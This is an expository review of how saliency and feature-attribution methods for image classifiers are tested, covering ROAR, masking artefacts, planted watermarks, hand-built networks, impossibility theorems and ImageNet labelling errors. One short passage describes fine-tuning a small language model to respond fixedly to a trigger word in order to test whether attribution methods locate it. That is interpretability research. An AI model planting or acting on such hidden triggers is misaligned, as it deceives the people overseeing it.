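Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had never been trained on such images.

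Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A better saliency method should cause a larger drop.

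Hooker and colleagues illustrated the benefit of retraining with a small artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 useless features first, as the worst possible importance ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

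On three large photograph collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did much better than random.

Retraining lets the network adapt to the altered images, but it also produces a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose a network recognises snowmobiles only from the machine, and a faithful map highlights the machine. If ROAR removes the machine from every image, a new network can learn to use the helmet and reach the same accuracy, so ROAR would give the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall when the inputs contain redundant information, and they use several levels of removal partly for this reason.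 ROAR directly measures how much information about the label remains in the images.

The shape of the masked area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of masking half of each bird photograph in a dataset, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when scattered random pixels were masked, but only 28% when one random rectangle was masked. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

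This gives blurry maps an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, which cannot add information about the network, yet the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, improved in 78 of 81. They also constructed an example in which processing a map removes all its information about the model but still improves its score. Smooth maps also tend to get higher overlap scores, so a method could do well on both ROAR and overlap with G merely because its maps consist of large patches.

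ROAR is also limited for studying confusers because it gives one result for a whole dataset. About three quarters of the original ResNet50's ImageNet predictions were right, so a method could do well on average and still give misleading maps for the wrong predictions.

### Random masks and masking values

LIME, occlusion and RISE also have the problem of unfamiliar images, because they make their maps by running the network on masked inputs. Their scores therefore partly reflect how the network handles masked photographs. Retraining does not help here, because the aim is to explain the original network.

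The masking value can even reverse the sign of an occlusion score. Suppose a network's output for "tractor" is 1 minus the brightness of one patch, because tyres are dark. A tyre with brightness 0.1 gives an output of 0.9. Masking it with grey, at 0.5, lowers the output by 0.4, so the tyre appears to be evidence for "tractor". Masking it with black, at 0, raises the output by 0.1, so the same tyre appears to be evidence against it. An analyst can repeat the calculation with a blurred patch, an average colour and black, and check whether S changes.

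LIME also varies between runs, because it draws its masks at random. With N masked copies of equal weight and each superpixel visible half the time, the standard error of a LIME coefficient is approximately

2s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the linear model fails to fit. Take the 1,000 copies that Boggust and colleagues used and suppose s is 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.013. If the true coefficients of the fifth and sixth superpixels are 0.05 and 0.04, they will swap places in roughly 29% of runs.

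This matters because S contained the top five. Suppose the object consists of exactly those five superpixels, all of equal size, and the sixth lies on the background. If the sixth replaces one of the five, both coverages fall from 1 to 0.8 and IoU falls from 1 to 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.7, the prediction would no longer count as human aligned, even though the network and the photograph are the same. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but no more accurate. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

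### Stability under small changes

Stability tests alter the input slightly and check whether the map stays similar. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that in the usual versions, weaknesses of the network are often mistaken for weaknesses of the saliency method. If the network's answer changes, a faithful map may have to change too. In one of the paper's examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

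They count an altered input x̃ as similar to x only if both

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ

‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

hold, where F is the network's score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability. The limits δ and ρ restrict how far the score and the image may move. A second network generates such inputs, and the stability score is the average distance between their maps and the original map, so lower is better.

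This is fairer than adding noise and ignoring the output, but a network can produce similar outputs for different reasons. For example, min(1, x1 + x2) is 1 at (1, 0) because of the object and 1 at (0, 1) because of the background, so a faithful map has to differ between the two inputs. The limit ρ is meant to exclude such large changes, but a network might switch from one piece of evidence to another even when the input changes only slightly.

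Some tests instead require the map to change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shuffles the pixels of each photograph to check that the map changes, and also randomises ten layers of the network. It reports these checks alongside overlap with annotated objects, which is sensible because stability alone is easy to achieve. A map that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable and often overlaps with G, like the centre baseline in the pointing game.

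## Tests on models whose real reasons are known

A saliency map can change when researchers randomise the network, stay stable under irrelevant changes, and still highlight the wrong features. To catch this error, they need to already know which features the network uses.

To test saliency methods against a model's real reasons, researchers can build the data or the network so that only certain features can produce the right answers. Human annotations cannot supply those reasons. If a network recognises snowmobiles from helmets, an accurate saliency map will overlap little with the annotated snowmobile, and finding such networks is a main reason to use saliency methods.

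### Planting a feature the network must use

A network may ignore an added feature even if it predicts the label, so adding one is not enough to establish the network's real reasons. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The background in that benchmark perfectly predicted the label. A network trained on it reached high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone and both together, so nobody could say which a correct saliency map should highlight.

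Their own procedure weakens the original evidence first:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter part of the image according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.
3. Train a network and check that its accuracy exceeds max(r, 1 − r), the most it could expect without using the alteration.

With r = 0.5, the new labels are unrelated to the original content, so a network that doesn't use the watermark can do no better than chance. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must be using the altered area, and a correct map should place almost all importance there. In images without a watermark, this area is where the watermark would have been, because its absence identifies the negative class.

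Zhou and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-34 to distinguish pairs of similar bird species in images altered with watermarks, blur, noise, or changes of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its importance inside altered areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead an analyst about the reason for a negative prediction. SHAP also gave more importance to watermarks in larger type, which is a drawback when looking for artefacts that are easy to miss.

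The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Recurrent networks with attention weights reached over 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

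### Rules that involve several objects

A model that relies on a single planted feature is an easy test for a saliency method. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, used small black images containing up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the small box decides the label when the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. Kim and colleagues checked that each network labeled new images of every combination of objects almost perfectly, including images that differ in only one object.

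A map counted as successful if more than half of its importance fell on the objects that the rule uses for that image. For simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related method deconvolution did not. When an irrelevant object appeared, importance shifted to it from the relevant object, although the rule had not changed. For complex rules, only one method succeeded on every combination, and only for one of the five rules. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every visible object, whichever rule the network followed. Scores dropped further when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

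Even a known rule doesn't always determine the right saliency map. Under the complex rule above, an image with both boxes and the letter B has the label 1 because both boxes are present, so Kim and colleagues list the boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But if the large box is removed, the label is still 1 because of the letter. The large box is therefore unneeded, and the letter alone would be sufficient. Since it is reasonable for a method that tests what happens when features are absent to credit the letter, some of the failures on complex rules may be disagreements about what importance means, but this doesn't explain the failures on simple rules.

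### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set each network's weights directly instead of training it, so that it computes a known function exactly. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test isolates one function of a program. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores for four of these functions. An error of zero is perfect, and errors are comparable only within a column.

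| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | A value of 0 is meaningful | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME, linear fit | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table handles the weighted sum. Gradient × input fails badly when a value of 0 matters, because it multiplies by that 0. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling approximate the same quantity but have very different errors, so the approximation probably causes much of Kernel SHAP's error. The benchmark computes its correct scores by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually 0, which favours methods that represent a missing input in the same way.

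Errors can also come from the software. In another test, DeepLIFT's average error was 62.9 in a widely used library and fell to 0 after Lee and colleagues corrected where the library applied a normalisation step.

They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Masking one token at a time assigned all of the importance to the trigger, compared with 67% for Shapley value sampling and 4% for integrated gradients. Masking suits this test because the trigger is needed for the response. For a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned more than 8% of the importance to the trigger.

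### Suppressors

Benchmarks of this kind often assume that a feature unrelated to the label should get no importance. But a good model may need such a feature. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let n be noise that has nothing to do with the label, and suppose the model sees

x1 = y + n

x2 = n

The best model computes x1 − x2, which equals y. On its own, x2 carries no information about the label, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so in absolute terms x2 looks as important as x1. A translucent watermark across a photograph of a dog could be a suppressor. Even if the watermark appears equally often on cats and dogs, the network may use it to recover what lies underneath.

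*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. By that definition, any score for x2 is a mistake. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that several methods make this mistake when features are correlated, and that keeping only the top-ranked features typically does not fix it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists popular methods that tend to make the same mistake.

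Whether highlighting x2 is a mistake depends on the question. Replacing x2 with 0 changes the output from y to y + n, so x2 drives the output, and a map that left it out would misdescribe the model. An analyst makes an error by reading the map as a list of evidence for the label. For example, if S contains a streetcar and the street around it, the network may be using the street only to correct for the lighting, which would not be a shortcut.

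Suppressors also make SHAP's 69% score in the test by Zhou and colleagues harder to interpret. To detect a brightened patch, a network may compare it with its surroundings, which carry no information about the label by themselves. Assigning some importance outside the altered area would then be correct, so a perfect map might score below 100%.

### The watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps respond to what a network has learned about a feature or to how much the feature stands out in the picture. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a pale, translucent logo with text. They trained networks in three settings:

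- **Informative:** the watermark appears on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats.
- **Uninformative:** it appears on half of each.
- **Absent:** it never appears in training.

Each setting had 25 networks, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points. The table shows their ROC-AUC for telling dogs from cats.

| Training setting | Test images with informative watermark | Test images with uninformative watermark | Test images without watermark |
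|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Uninformative | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Absent | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the top row used the watermark as evidence, since their accuracy fell 13 percentage points when it stopped predicting the label. The networks in the middle row did about equally well on all three kinds of test image.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test photograph, once with the watermark and once without. For each map, they divided the average pixel importance in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. If maps reflect the evidence a network has learned to use, this ratio should be much higher for networks trained with the informative watermark. Instead, it was about 2 when the watermark was visible and about 1 when it was not, in all three training settings.

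They expressed the result as R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains. The table compares the networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks, and includes an edge detector, which uses no network.

| Map | R² for whether the watermark is visible | R² for whether it was informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
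| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |

With all three training settings included, visibility still explained between 45% and 67% for the five saliency methods. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). An earlier study had concluded from LRP maps that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and got the same kind of map from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The earlier map was therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, though the shortcut may have been real.

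R² understates the effect of the second factor because it depends on the square of a difference. For integrated gradients, R² values of 70% and 2% mean that making the watermark informative changed the ratio about one sixth as much as making it visible. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it was informative, but an analyst looking at one network could hardly use so small a difference. For every method except LRP-αβ, the two distributions were almost impossible to tell apart by eye.

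The maps gave watermarks the most importance for the networks trained without them. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that maps reflect the picture more than the model. But these networks also did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks must have affected some of their outputs. The maps may have been partly accurate in showing that the watermark mattered to these networks, and misleading only as evidence that the networks had learned a shortcut.

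#### Brightness, edges and the choice of zero

The watermark brightens the picture and adds sharp edges. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the study with an inverted colour code, in which 0 stands for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures were the same, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was visible. Integrated gradients did the same, except for networks trained without watermarks, where the importance did not noticeably change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance.

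For integrated gradients, a zero baseline favors bright pixels under the usual encoding and dark pixels under the inverted one. Part of the result therefore reflects this known weakness of zero baselines, and another baseline might have reduced it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest a more general cause: methods that behave much like gradient × input may also share its tendency to act like an edge detector.

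In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues made lightness informative by darkening half of the animal photographs and lightening half of the vehicle photographs in the training data. The networks learned this shortcut thoroughly, and their ROC-AUC fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the label. Yet the importance that four of the five methods assigned to the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test photograph was. The exception was deconvolution, which gave altered lightness extra importance only when lightness had predicted the label in training.

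#### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues used one small convolutional architecture for each experiment and left the saliency methods at their default settings. They did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE or occlusion. They also took absolute values, which removed the sign showing whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". A network that has learned to associate watermarks with dogs might differ from the others mainly in that sign.

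Other evidence suggests that learning can make a large difference to saliency scores. In *XAI-Units*, Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients assigned 95% of the importance to the shape. When the backgrounds helped to predict the shape, that share fell to 53%, with large differences between training runs. The shapes still stood out from the backgrounds, so visibility cannot explain the drop.

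### When the labelled object stands out

The labelled object in an ImageNet photograph is usually in focus, with sharp edges and strong contrast, so a map that responds to edges and contrast will overlap with G whatever features the network used.

This weakens the labels "human aligned" and "confuser" equally, because both depend on a close match between S and G. In the photograph of the moped that ResNet50 called a "motor scooter", the saliency method might highlight the vehicle because it stands out, even though something else caused the error. The reverse can happen with sufficient context, where the method could highlight a bright helmet instead of the dark snowmobile that the network was using.

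The watermark study does not cover LIME, which produced the maps for the moped and snowmobile photographs. It is more directly relevant to the grid of 48 vehicle examples in *Shared Interest*, which includes integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP. A simple control would be to compute the overlap between G and an edge map of the same photograph. If the edge map matches G as well as the saliency map does, the saliency map's match is little reason to believe that the network used the object.

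Benchmarks with planted features have the same weakness. Clark and colleagues point out that artificial lesions inserted into medical images may be easy to see, which would make any method that favours visible structure look better than it is. They call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

In all these tests, the researchers know which feature to look for, but an analyst checking a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to the matching class,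 and as normal if every signal switched less than 10%.

The maps helped when the signal was a visible tag and the analyst knew about it, but normal networks produced similar maps. The table shows how similar, measured by SSIM, the maps for the dog photographs were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
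| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal than those of the network that used the tag. On the hand X-rays, all four methods separated the two kinds of network better. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

To simulate an unknown signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the signal. They conclude that the maps would not alert an analyst. Their results support this less clearly, because three of the four methods gave a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on X-rays of hands, which they class as weak similarity. The maps did differ, but an analyst with a single network has nothing to compare them with, and maps from two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer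 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation expose an unknown signal and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For networks that relied on a planted signal, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible signals. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty networks.

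### What theory rules out

Better engineering may fix some of these failures, but there are also mathematical limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

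Suppose an analyst uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "the output stays flat when this feature changes" and "the output rises". The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are taken for the least favourable model. Choosing between the hypotheses by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit.

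For a function f of one feature, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 gives that feature a score of f(1) − f(0).

| Function | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 |
| \|2x − 1\| | 0 | 2 |

The first function has a high score although small changes to the input have no effect, while the second has a score of 0 although small changes have a strong effect. The proof generalises this by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing the function along the path to the baseline until the score takes any chosen value. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to represent such functions.

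That is a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well each method's attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels by small amounts, so they don't show how well a saliency map predicts the effect of masking a whole object.

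*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Many equally accurate models may then rely on the features to different degrees. One network might rely more on the snowmobile and another more on the helmet. A ranking that always puts the same feature first is wrong about one of these networks, so a faithful ranking has to change when retraining produces the other network. The same photograph could therefore move from "human aligned" to "sufficient context" after retraining, with no change in accuracy.

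Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. This can take many runs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs detect such an effect in one feature with a probability of about 92%. For ten pixels together, they estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. Testing whether a prediction stays the same when the true features are masked takes only one run for a given masking baseline.

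## When the true features drive a wrong prediction

In both confusers and insufficient subsets, the prediction is wrong and S lies on the annotated object. S covers most of the object in a confuser and little of it in an insufficient subset. If the saliency map is accurate, the network relied on the object in both cases, so the error must have another explanation. The given label may be wrong, or the predicted label may also be correct. The network may also have confused two similar classes, used only part of the object, or responded to the wrong property, such as texture instead of shape.

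### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, trace many of ImageNet's labelling problems to how it was built. Its builders collected pictures from the web for each class, then asked crowd workers only whether the named object was present, so a worker could confirm that a picture showed a moped without having to consider "motor scooter".

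Some ImageNet classes barely differ, such as laptops and notebook computers. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to class names, classified 45% of the training photographs labelled "laptop" as notebooks and only 36% as laptops. The wording of a class name also matters. OpenCLIP recognised 42% of the pictures in one class when it was named "vespa" and 82% when it was named "motor scooter". Other labels are wrong or unnecessarily general. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) cites a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and an agaric labelled "mushroom".

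*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) summarises how several teams relabelled parts of ImageNet between 2020 and 2022. One team had experts review the predictions of 72 models on 40,000 photographs, and another estimated that at least 5.8% of the labels were wrong. The teams often disagreed. According to Kisel and colleagues, 57% of the validation photographs had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set.

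In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs from scratch, using trained annotators who drew boxes around the objects. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. By their counts, about two thirds of the mislabeled photographs show an object from a different ImageNet class, and the rest show no object from any ImageNet class.

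Photographs that a network misclassifies are more likely than others to have a wrong label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new annotations to check many networks' mistakes. One ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. All 66 networks in one group misclassified the same 1,892 photographs, and 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single kind of object for which no network named a class that was present.

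But the network can be wrong even when the original label is also wrong. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the new ones. Their figures imply that about two thirds of its errors under the new labels fall on the 9% of photographs whose original label was wrong. These photographs may be hard for both people and networks to classify, or EVA-02 may have learned typical labelling mistakes from its training data.

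Wrong labels also hide errors. Guo examined the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs, and found that corrected labels turned 26% of the best model's errors into right answers but 13% of its right answers into errors, so its accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. A confuser may therefore be a human-aligned prediction on a mislabeled image, and some predictions counted as human aligned should be counted as confusers.

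### Several true labels

Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation photographs show objects from more than one class. Earlier estimates from relabelling ranged from 11% to 22%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators initially marked every object they could find, so it depends on how closely people look. Peychev and colleagues attribute up to 60% of models' errors against the original labels to missing labels for these additional objects.

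Most of these errors should not be confusers, because S usually lies on the second object, as with the moped called a "church".

A confuser arises when both labels fit the same pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to find small sufficient sets of pixels for 15 networks. For a photograph labelled "home theater", one network agreed with the label and two others predicted "television". Both answers can be right, since a home theatre normally includes a television.

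### Similar classes

Many errors remain even with a complete list of true labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five reviewers examine 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion parameters, made on 20,000 photographs. Experts had already listed the acceptable labels for these photographs. The panel still judged 298 of the predictions to be correct or unclear, or found the label at fault. It sorted the other 378 by cause and rated about 40% of them as major, meaning a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

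Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to do the same sorting. They divided most of ImageNet's classes into 161 groups, each containing classes that an untrained person might confuse. If the prediction and a true label belong to the same group, the program counts the error as a confusion of similar classes. If the two classes often appear in the same photographs, it counts the error as a spurious correlation. The program assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits. The table compares its results for ViT-3B with the panel's.

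| Cause of error | Panel | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| An object that has no ImageNet class but resembles one that does | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| An unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| Unexplained | – | 16.4% |

The panel and the program reached similar totals but often disagreed about individual errors. The panel attributed 52 errors to spurious correlations, but the program put only 7 of them in that category. They agreed much more on similar classes, where the program matched the panel on 192 of its 242 cases.

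Across 962 models, confusions between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the errors on plants and animals and 50% of those on man-made objects. In a typical case from the panel's review, ViT-3B classified a kuvasz as a Great Pyrenees, both of which are large white dogs.

Neither study used saliency maps, so these shares describe all errors, not just confusers. We expect similar classes to be even more common among confusers, because many of the other errors involve a second object or the background. But the category shows only that the two classes resemble each other. If a network called a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees because of the snow around it, the program would still count this as a confusion of similar classes.

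This cause is also hard to separate from wrong labels, because people confuse the same classes. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original label was right for 68% of the images labeled "mink", 44% of those labeled "weasel", 32% of those labeled "polecat" and 2% of those labeled "black-footed ferret". Most photographs in the last class showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. A network that predicted "polecat" for one of these photographs would be counted as wrong, although domestic ferrets descend from the European polecat. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

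### Part of the object, or the wrong property

In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the best network of each architecture classified a photograph of a grey fox as a "hyena". People can recognise a grey fox by its tail, which has a black stripe and a black tip. The sets of pixels that ReX found lay around the middle and rear of the body, and none included the tail.

The pixel sets show that the networks could reach the wrong answer, "hyena", without the tail, but not that the tail had no effect. ReX searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce "hyena". The tail is evidence for "grey fox", so ReX would not need to include it, whether or not it affected the network. The tail may still have raised the score for "grey fox", but by too little to change the outcome.

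A network can also use the whole object but respond to the wrong property. When ResNet50 called the spotted English setter a "Dalmatian", it may have given too much weight to the pattern of the coat and too little to the shape of the head. Conversely, a network can give too much weight to shape and too little to material. Vasudevan and colleagues describe pieces of dough, shaped roughly like puzzle pieces, that ViT-3B called a "jigsaw puzzle".

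These studies don't show how common such errors are, because neither classification has a category for them. Some probably count as confusions of similar classes and others as unexplained. Speculating about a small difference in error rates, Peychev and colleagues suggest that one family of convolutional networks may rely more on texture than transformers do.

### Why overlap cannot separate these causes

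The coverage scores compare two sets of pixels. They contain no information about what the network computed from those pixels.

If we swap a network's outputs for "moped" and "motor scooter", it will call every moped it used to recognise a "motor scooter". The map for the predicted class still comes from the same computation, so S does not change, and neither does G. Every human-aligned moped prediction therefore becomes a confuser with the same scores.

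The home theatre photograph is a natural example. One network answered "home theater" and another answered "television", but their pixel sets had similar positions and sizes. Knowing the location of the evidence would not help anyone guess which network gave which answer.

Kelly and colleagues found that wrong predictions needed slightly larger sets of pixels, by about 2.6% of the image. But average set sizes differed far more between architectures, so the size of a single set is weak evidence of whether the prediction is right, and no evidence of what caused an error.

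### Comparing the maps for two classes

Setting the map for the true class beside the map for the predicted class can reveal differences that either map alone would hide. Suppose two networks give the fox photograph these scores:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "hyena" | 3 × body | 3 × body |
| Score for "grey fox" | 2 × body | 2 × body + 0.5 × tail |

When both features are present, each equal to 1, both networks predict "hyena". The scores for "hyena" and "grey fox" are 3 and 2 in network A, and 3 and 2.5 in network B. The two networks have identical maps for "hyena". Only the maps for "grey fox" show that the tail has no effect in network A and raises the score for the right answer in network B.

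It is often clearer to subtract one map from the other. For plain gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values,

map of (hyena score − grey fox score) = map for "hyena" − map for "grey fox"

provided that both maps keep their signs and use the same baseline. For network B the difference is +1 for the body and −0.5 for the tail. The body favours the wrong answer, and the tail favours the right one.

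Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the maps for different classes may look essentially the same. Her example is a photograph of a dog with one map for "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". Both highlight much the same parts of the dog, and neither shows why those parts would suggest a flute. Rudin also criticises researchers who show only the map for the correct class, because such a map can look convincing even if the network is always wrong.

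Rudin's explanation is that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, but similar maps can also follow from simple arithmetic. If a network has only two classes, their probabilities p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so for every pixel

∂p₁/∂xᵢ = −∂p₂/∂xᵢ

An analyst who takes absolute values gets two identical maps, whatever the network has learned. The maps are also nearly identical on ImageNet when "moped" and "motor scooter" share almost all the probability. The analyst can avoid this particular problem by keeping the signs and using the class scores before they are converted to probabilities.

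The maps for different classes are not always alike. Boggust and colleagues built a tool that computes plain-gradient maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and lists the classes whose maps best match a region marked by the user. When they marked the hat in a photograph of an otterhound and a person in a hat, the top three classes were "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". When they marked the dog's face and body, the top three were dog breeds, but none was "otterhound".

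So the maps separated hats from dogs but did not single out the right breed. This seriously limits their use for confusers, which often involve two classes as similar as two breeds. A clear difference between the two maps suggests which parts to test, but even when the maps look the same, the network may be responding to different properties of the same pixels.

### Editing the object

An analyst can find out which part or property of the object matters by editing the object, leaving the background unchanged, and comparing the scores for the true and predicted classes before and after the edit. Masking the whole object does not reveal this.

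| Suspected cause | Edit | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The network does not use a distinguishing part | Paint out the fox's tail | The scores for "grey fox" and "hyena" barely change |
| The network uses that part but gives it too little weight | Paint out the fox's tail | The score for "grey fox" falls |
| The network relies on the coat more than the shape | Give the setter a plain coat | The score for "Dalmatian" falls sharply |
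| The object is an unusual example of its class | Replace it with a typical example | The prediction becomes correct |

To establish that a label is wrong, someone who knows the classes has to look at the original photograph and perhaps find out where it came from, because editing the image cannot prove it.

The edited area can look unnatural, and the network may respond to that instead of to the intended change. One control is to make an equally large edit that should not affect the prediction. Another is to cut out the object and paste it back unchanged. If the control moves the scores as much as the real edit does, the result is not evidence that the intended change had an effect.

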